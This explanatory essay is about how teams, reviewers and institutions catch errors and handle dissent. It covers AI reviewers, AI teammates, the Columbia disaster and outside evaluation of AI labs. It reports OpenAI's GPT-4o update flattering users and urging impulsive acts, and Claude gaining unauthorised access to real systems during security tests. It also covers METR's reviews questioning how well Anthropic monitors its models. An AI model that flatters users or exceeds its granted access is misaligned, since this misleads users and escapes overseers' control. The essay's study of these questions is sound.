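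An AI can also anchor on its own earlier answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that judged whether criticisms of scientific papers were sound, assessing all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. After starting with a mistaken idea about one paper, it couldn't assess later criticisms on their merits, even when they concerned the paper's actual subject. On another paper, it rated three similar concerns as significant for nearly identical reasons, while experts considered them marginal. Someone who wants separate judgements from an AI should therefore ask for each one in a new conversation.

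### Proofs that a computer can check

In all of these trials, a review ends in an opinion that another reviewer might dispute. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how many people already accept the theorem.

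On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

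A group led by the mathematician Johan Commelin took up the request. By mid-2021 they had checked the part Scholze was unsure about, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem. They spent most of that time translating the argument into a form Lean could read.

Ten LLMs that find an argument convincing may all have overlooked the same gap, but the kernel rejects a proof with a gap. Repeating the kernel's check on another computer guards against a faulty or altered installation.

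People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. If a definition were wrong, every computer would repeat the error, because they would all be checking the same statement. Checking these things is much easier than reading the whole proof. The method stops being useful for many ordinary decisions because they depend on facts like the clinic's opening hours, which a computer can't check the way it checks multiplication.

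Experts can also find faults other than logical errors. For example, a proof may rest on earlier work that its authors did not credit. Lean can't detect this, because a missing credit doesn't make any step invalid. A committee of experts can consider both whether the theorem is true and whether the authors treated other researchers fairly.

### When AI writes more code than people can review

Most software has no complete formal statement of what it should do, so people still review much of it by reading. Programmers submit each proposed change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change becomes part of the product. If AI doubles the number of changes, reviewers must either spend twice as long reviewing or give each change half as much time.

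Suppose a firm's developers use AI to submit twice as many pull requests, and the share that the firm later reverses stays the same. This would be encouraging, because many careless changes would probably raise that share. But the number of reversals would still double, for example from 20 out of 1,000 changes to 40 out of 2,000.

Reversals also count only the faults that somebody notices. As with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, a low figure could mean few mistakes or that people are missing them. Overloaded reviewers might let through more faults and take longer to discover them. To tell the difference, a firm could give a random sample of changes a second, more thorough review and count the faults the first one missed.

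An AI reviewer could do some of the extra work, though it may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. The firm could also assign two people to the riskiest changes and one to the rest, as the Swedish radiologists did. It would first need evidence that its risk score picks out most of the serious faults. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the Swedish trial's program on past scans, in which scans that scored 10 contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected at screening.

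## How AI teammates change the way colleagues work together

An AI teammate takes part while people are still working out a plan, whereas a reviewer usually sees it once it's finished. The teammate can therefore change how colleagues treat one another as well as what they decide. If the AI raises objections, colleagues may find it easier to add their own, or they may leave the criticism to the AI. A count of all objections wouldn't distinguish the two, because it combines those from people and the AI. Whether people still object matters because they can raise problems the AI has no information about. In the vaccination clinic, an AI with only the draft could check the arithmetic but couldn't know that one of the six nurses had booked that weekend off.

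### A talkative AI in a short discussion

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nia Nixon and colleagues, University of California, Irvine, July 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and played a team member called Clever Lamarr. Each team had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit while a storm was building. Midway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

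The researchers measured how much people picked up on what others had written by using software to compare the meaning of each message with earlier ones. They also surveyed the students about the experience.

| Students' average score | Teams with an AI | All-human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to teammates' messages | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Having their own messages taken up | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

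The AI was the most talkative member of all 16 teams it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages. Students who worked with it were about a third less responsive than students in teams without it, and they felt that influence was shared less equally. The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Students in both kinds of team contributed similar amounts of new information, so the AI seems to have reduced how much people responded to ideas rather than how many they had. That could matter for catching errors, because an objection is less useful if nobody responds to it.

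Students in the AI teams had one human colleague to respond to, instead of the two in all-human teams, which is a serious problem for this comparison. Adding the AI to teams of three students, or comparing the AI teams with pairs of students, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer people. Each student also participated less in the AI teams, which SmarterArticles treats as a sign that the AI crowded people out. But both kinds of team had three speakers, so if the measure is each speaker's share of the conversation, a talkative AI lowers the students' average share.

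Within the AI teams, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.81 to −0.03. The study also did not randomly assign how much the AI talked, and the AI may have talked more in some teams because the two students had little to say to each other.

In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the consultant Scott Graffius (2026) also objects that the AI was a small model with one fixed personality and a limit of 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) per reply. This limit may help explain why each message added so little. The AI teams included only three men, and the study had no strong measure of decision quality. The results therefore apply more to one talkative chatbot among strangers than to AI teammates in general.

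Other experiments have found different patterns. In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), teams of two people and an AI divided the talking less evenly than teams of three people, measured by word count, and members took up the AI's ideas less than one another's. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI spoke less often and more briefly than all-human teams. As the task became harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with an AI talked less. If real teams do the same, colleagues would share less information on harder tasks, when they need it more.

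### Critical and supportive teammates

*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 students in 97 groups of three. In about two thirds of the groups, one member was an AI designed either to support the others and seek consensus or to challenge them. The students thought both of their teammates were other students.

A critical AI doesn't necessarily make people talk less. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much people wrote or how evenly they took part between groups with no AI, a supportive AI and a critical AI. The median was 10 messages per person without an AI, 12 with a supportive one and 11 with a critical one. But people may have written just as much while leaving the objections to the AI, and message counts can't rule that out.

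People may still feel less comfortable speaking up. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), teams of two people and a critical AI reported lower psychological safety and poorer discussions than all-human teams. A supportive AI improved ratings of the discussion but had no significant effect on safety. Many participants in such experiments mistake the AI for a person, so they may be reacting to what seems like a disagreeable colleague. When Lee and colleagues' AI openly posted counterarguments, junior members felt less marginalised. A clearly labelled AI may therefore be able to criticise a plan with less social harm, although its objections may be easier to ignore.

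### Influence that outlasts the conversation with an AI

An AI can also affect a discussion it isn't part of. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked people to answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathetic or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with another person. In these discussions, people used some of the AI's language, beyond the words that anyone doing the same task would be likely to use.

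In the second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. Riedl and colleagues varied how helpful the assistant was and how human it sounded, then analysed what the teams talked about and when. The assistant influenced the words people used, the topics they focused on together and their shared understanding of the task. It also affected social cohesion, which the researchers measured partly through pronouns such as "we". They report that these effects appeared even when people didn't trust the assistant much.

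Shared language can save a team time working out what members mean, but it can also make it harder to notice that they got an idea from the same source. If the clinic's leader and pharmacist had both started calling 2,016 "weekend capacity" because the same assistant did, they would have seemed to agree independently. It is still a guess that people who pick up an AI's language also become worse at noticing its mistakes, because the experiments didn't test this.

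### Asking an AI instead of a colleague

People at work often consult an AI privately before or instead of talking to anyone. teaiops' *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which half of employees said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. The figure doesn't measure how often they did so or whether the conversations they skipped would have been useful.

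*Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues*, an October 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, reports a survey of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. Trust and coordination were at least 20 per cent lower where people turned to AI instead of a teammate, according to Werdmuller's summary of the results in *AI can weaken relationships between people* (2026). Werdmuller describes this as a drop that follows when people start asking an AI, but an association in a survey can't establish that.

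People who already distrust their colleagues have more reason to ask an AI. Suppose 100 workers trust their team and 100 don't, and that 20 of the trusting workers and 60 of the others usually ask an AI first. Only 25 per cent of those who ask an AI first would then trust their team, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, even if using AI had no effect on trust. Remote work, staff shortages or a poor manager could also weaken a team while making an AI the easiest place to get help. When the same person reports on both their AI use and their team, a bad week can affect both answers.

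A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to an AI. The difference in loneliness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was still present two weeks after participants resumed using AI.

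This supports the idea that AI replaces some requests for help. It doesn't show that AI reduces trust between colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues didn't set out to measure. Losing those requests could still make errors harder to catch, because asking for help also tells a colleague what someone is working on. If the clinic's leader had asked the pharmacist how many injections six nurses could give in a weekend, the pharmacist would have had to work out the figure herself.

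### What happens after the first session

Colleagues can get used to an AI or lose patience with it over time, which a single session can't show. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams that worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions for five weeks. The researchers randomly gave nine teams an AI that challenged quick agreement and the other eight an AI that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. No team worked without an AI, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

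After each session, students rated whether their team had combined ideas, built on one another's points and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive AI gave themselves lower ratings than teams with the challenging AI at first, but higher ratings by the end. Yet students rated the supportive AI as less helpful in every session. A manager who chose the AI that students found more helpful in the first week would have picked the challenging one, and might have missed a slower improvement in how people worked together.

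The evidence for this reversal is modest. The rating combined only three questions, whose answers were only moderately consistent. The researchers left one session out of the main analysis because of technical problems, and they revised both AIs after the first session. Nixon and colleagues argue that the revision doesn't bias the comparison because they changed both AIs at the same time, but it could have helped one kind of AI more than the other. The students also rated their own teamwork, so the study doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

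This AI talked less than the one in the mountain-rescue experiment. The software limited it to about 30 per cent of the messages, slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and an AI. The limit is a simple precaution against the AI dominating the discussion, but nobody has yet compared different limits in the same experiment.

Longer-term evidence from real work comes from Google. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that more than 20 teams used over five months. The agent had its own account, joined group chats and could act without being asked. It scheduled meetings, reported software bugs and pointed out when a project had drifted from earlier decisions. It produced over 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

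The agent often disrupted work by failing to follow a team's unwritten rules. People also disagreed about what it was and how to treat it. They were more willing to let it act on its own if they didn't feel it took control away from them, and some thought it should earn that freedom gradually. Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with different opinions, so the interviews can show what kinds of problem arise but not how common they are. Everyone who worked with the agent had agreed to have it on their team, and some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although they had no access to the full interviews.

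Two of the agent's features could affect whether the group notices errors. The agent could suggest moving a conversation out of the group chat if the discussion seemed to be going off track. This keeps the chat focused, but a late objection can look like a distraction, and moving it would hide it from others who share the doubt. The agent also kept its private conversations with each person separate from the group. This protects a junior colleague who confides a concern, but the group learns of it only if that colleague also raises it there.

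### When an AI supplies a colleague's expertise

The strongest evidence that an AI can do part of a colleague's job comes from a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) had 791 professionals spend a day developing solutions to real product problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators judged the proposals, and participants knew that the best ones would go to business leaders.

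People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but with it both groups made more balanced proposals. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI makes work socially worse. The University of Kansas has publicised another favourable result, that AI use encouraged coordination between co-workers (Niccum, 2026, *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds*).

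The results from Procter & Gamble and Irvine don't directly conflict, because someone can write a better proposal with an AI and still talk less to colleagues. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured the quality of proposals and how people felt, while the Irvine researchers measured how people responded to each other.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* also reports that AI improved the ideas people came up with but did little to help them pick the best one. Finding a mistake depends more on judging a proposal than on generating it. An AI can supply what commercial staff generally know, but not what a particular colleague learned from a customer that morning. If an AI helps both specialists produce similar balanced proposals, they may have less to disagree about, which the hidden profile experiments suggest could be a loss.

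### Calling an AI an employee

Some companies give AI agents names and places on the organisational chart. Several business publications have reported that managers check an AI's work less carefully when it is described as an employee. The reports are based on *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group's research institute.

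The experiment involved 1,261 managers and executives, and the researchers counted responses from 813 of them as reliable, according to SUCCESS. The participants worked in human resources or finance and regularly reviewed job descriptions or budgets, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Each had 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone checked the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee.

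The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) notes that labelling an AI an employee rather than a tool made little difference overall. The label did affect managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that these managers monitored the AI employee's work 16 per cent less intensively than the AI tool's. They also placed more of the responsibility for errors on the AI. One manager described how people at work talk about an agent called Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

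BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention that the effect was concentrated in one group, so a reader could easily conclude that the label affects managers everywhere.

About 23 per cent of the managers worked at companies with AI on the chart, which leaves fewer than 100 people per label in that group. The abstract of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* in the AEA RCT Registry, describes comparing the three labels but doesn't mention dividing managers by company. Differences that appear only in part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance, particularly if researchers divide it in several ways. Companies that put AI on the chart may also differ from others in how much they trust it. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment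 at such companies, and calling an agent a tool in the meantime has little downside.

Managers in this group also asked for more follow-up reviews when the work was attributed to an AI employee. These reviews could make up for the managers' own lighter checking, but only if the next reviewer examines the document afresh, which the clinic's pharmacist did not do.

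## Case reports from space flight, intelligence and AI companies

After a real failure, investigators have to work out from emails, minutes and interviews who saw the problem, whom they told and who could have acted, and some of the answers stay uncertain. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers plant the error and know who received it.

Investigators mostly write case reports when something has gone badly wrong, so the reports can't show how often a process works. Suppose a warning procedure stops 90 of 100 serious errors, and only the ten it misses lead to inquiries. Someone who read only those inquiries would think the procedure never worked. Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right, but the same files may contain equally urgent warnings about things that never happened.

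### The request for pictures of Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The impact speed was about 775 feet per second, according to the accident board's findings, reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The foam damaged the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

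NASA staff who reviewed film of the launch saw the strike the next day, but the film wasn't sharp enough to show the damage. Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked the manager Wayne Hale to look into getting pictures of the wing from the Department of Defense. According to a NASA teaching case (2013), Hale had the necessary security clearance, knew the rarely used procedure and agreed to try.

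Spaceflight Now reports that this was the first of three requests for images, and that the board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. One was an email that the engineer Rodney Rocha sent four days into the mission, asking whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing. He got no answer, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

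Rocha later asked for outside images on behalf of the engineers assessing the damage. He sent the request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command, so it didn't look like an official requirement. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed the pictures. She found no formal requirement and stopped the request without checking with the engineers assessing the damage. The military had already begun to act on it. Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

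The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model that earlier researchers had calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller. Managers knew that foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, and they wanted a good reason to ask for images. But the engineers needed the images to provide that reason. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, even though NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe.

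Most of the breakdown came after someone had spoken up. A course on speaking up might have persuaded Rocha to send his last email, though trials of such training have had mixed results. It wouldn't have taught Ham whom to ask. It is uncertain whether images would have saved the crew. NASA engineers who studied the question for the board thought that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew in time if managers had discovered the damage early and accepted a very risky launch.

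### What NASA did with the board's advice

In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as individuals. It found that the shuttle programme's safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". The safety organisation also depended on the shuttle programme for its money. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

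NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 it moved much of the authority to engineering managers at its field centres, keeping them outside the chain of command of the programmes they checked. In 2003 NASA had also opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests when somebody raised a concern.

The new arrangement was tested publicly in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery. They worried that more foam could break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

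The safe return is weak evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly, because a shuttle with a one in 50 chance of disaster would also usually come back. But unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, and he had to explain why he rejected it.

### Israel's standing devil's advocate

Most analysts in Israel's military intelligence directorate thought war unlikely before Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in 1973. After the war, the directorate created a devil's advocate unit, nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit's work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the division's assessments and write papers that argue against them. They send these directly to the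 head of intelligence and other senior decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise can't hold the papers back.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israeli press reports later said that the head of the unit had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation. This contradicted the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas from a major war. The reports describe a warning about Hamas's intentions, not a forecast of the date or scale of the attack. The papers are secret, so it is hard to judge how specific they were, who read them closely or what precautions they called for.

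An analyst whose job wasn't to disagree gave a more specific warning. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed Hamas invasion plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. In February 2025, the military published its own investigations and acknowledged that its intelligence officers had misjudged Hamas's intentions and its ability to carry out such an attack. The investigations didn't examine political leaders' decisions.

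Experiments on assigned dissent suggest that people may discount an argument that someone has been assigned to make. There is also a statistical reason to discount it. Suppose the chance of a major attack in any month is one in 200, and a devil's advocate warns in 80 per cent of the months before an attack and 20 per cent of other months. A warning then raises the probability of an attack from 0.5 per cent to about 2 per cent. If an analyst also warns in 80 per cent of the months before an attack but in only 2 per cent of other months, her warning raises it to about 17 per cent.

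Even a 2 per cent chance of such an attack could justify sending more troops to the border, although a commander who ignored the devil's advocate would be right 49 times out of 50. Someone who asks only whether a warning is probably right will dismiss most warnings of rare disasters, including those worth acting on. It's unclear whether the intelligence officers and commanders made this mistake in 2023 or thought the probability was close to zero.

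### OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model

People who raised doubts at OpenAI had to overcome good test results, rather than a shared belief about an enemy as in the Israeli case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

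OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

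OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The good measurements were less independent than they looked, because training and the trial with users both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on these ratings, and it thinks this may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If users liked being flattered, their ratings could push the model towards flattery in training and then make it look successful in the trial. The testers were using a different kind of evidence, so their vague doubts deserved more weight than one more unfavourable user rating.

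OpenAI's explanation of the cause is provisional. The company suspects that several changes to the model, each of which had looked beneficial, together caused the problem. Its account leaves out how many testers had doubts, how strongly they objected, who made the final decision, and how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they thought something was slightly off in half of all updates, blocking every such update would have been a poor policy.

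OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when trials with users looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let some users volunteer for earlier testing, and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates. These changes give testers' doubts a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI didn't give testers the power to block a launch.

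### METR's review of Anthropic

A company's own testers depend on it for their jobs, so some AI developers also let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review was not independent, because Claude belongs to the family of models that Anthropic was assessing.

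METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its own review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

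A reader who saw only the rating would miss how much the two sides disagreed. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable unless safeguards improve too. The same methods could then produce another reassuring rating when one was no longer justified.

METR's reviewers had also read material that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Examples in that material led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who read only the public report might have reasoned just as carefully and still reached too favourable a view.

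They still had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and gave Anthropic the right to veto it or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer may soften criticism to keep getting access. There is no sign that this happened here, and METR (2026) had already published an unfavourable review in May, concluding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

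### More access, more secrets

METR had much greater access for two further reviews, published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

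In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, and METR was uncertain how to interpret it.

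Anthropic had made such access part of its policy in October, while METR's staff were still working there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

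Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't withdraw its regulator's authority. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties can make evaluators reluctant to embarrass their friends, even if they refuse payment from the companies.

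One incident suggests that an outside reader can help even before it has written anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside reader, METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

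The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the same four serious cases and no others. This is reassuring about cases the earlier search might have missed by covering too few transcripts, but less reassuring about errors that Claude would tend to miss in transcripts from its own model family.

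### Two resignations

Staff who can't change a company's course can leave and say why. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Coxon argued that their safety work, which he didn't call fake, was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

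Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was a personal reply, so it doesn't establish the company's position. The same month, Amodei published the commitment to embedded evaluators.

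Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at the company, so the exchange doesn't fit the usual story of a dissenter whom colleagues refuse to believe. More psychological safety wouldn't have settled their disagreement. Their agreement about the danger also isn't independent confirmation of it, since they worked at the same company and probably knew many of the same arguments.

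David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. That month, Digital Market Reports reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is worth investigating because in his job he would have seen how the company turned internal evidence into public claims. But outsiders can check little in either his general description of the culture or OpenAI's general reply.

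Resigning shows that someone is serious, because they give up a job and perhaps a career, but not that they are right. They also lose access to new information, and the company has one fewer person willing to object.

### What California's law protects

SB 53, a California law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, gives some protection to employees who want to report a danger without resigning. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

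The protection has two limits. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models may fall outside it. It also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, which excludes a public post like Coxon's. Robinson's former job might fit the definition more easily, but his public criticism would also be excluded. Other employment laws may protect staff whom SB 53 does not.

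SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report such dangers. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. Under a similar rule, Rocha would at least have received a reply, though it could still have been a refusal. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports, which could start to show how often staff use the law, including in cases that never become public disputes.

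### Access, independence and the power to delay

| Who raised the concern | What they could see | What they depended on | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's engineers | Film of the strike, but no close images | NASA or its contractors for their jobs | Mission managers |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Secret intelligence | The military for their careers | Commanders and political leaders |
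| OpenAI's testers | The model itself | OpenAI for their jobs | OpenAI's managers |
| METR | Anthropic's internal report, and later its internal data | Anthropic for access, but not for payment | Anthropic's managers |
| Coxon and Robinson | Internal work until they left | The companies for their jobs until they left | The companies' managers |

Better access seems to reduce independence somewhat. METR learned more by working inside Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact much of what METR learned there. The Israeli unit had secret intelligence because its members were officers in the organisation they criticised. Separate funding, which the Columbia board recommended, removes only one source of pressure, since an official whose budget is secure may still want a promotion and an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back.

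None of the people who raised these concerns could delay the decision. Using such a power would have been least disruptive at OpenAI, where waiting a week to investigate the testers' doubts would have caused far less trouble than withdrawing a model that millions of people were using. Managers in a company racing its competitors may see every delay as a serious setback, which makes commitments to stop hard to keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute in which the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

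A power to delay also helps only when the mistake is to go ahead. In Israel, the mistake was to leave the border lightly defended, and on Columbia's flight, it was the managers' failure to request photographs. Delay would have changed nothing in either case. The devil's advocate would have needed the power to order a precaution, such as moving troops for a week, and Columbia's engineers would have needed the power to order the photographs.
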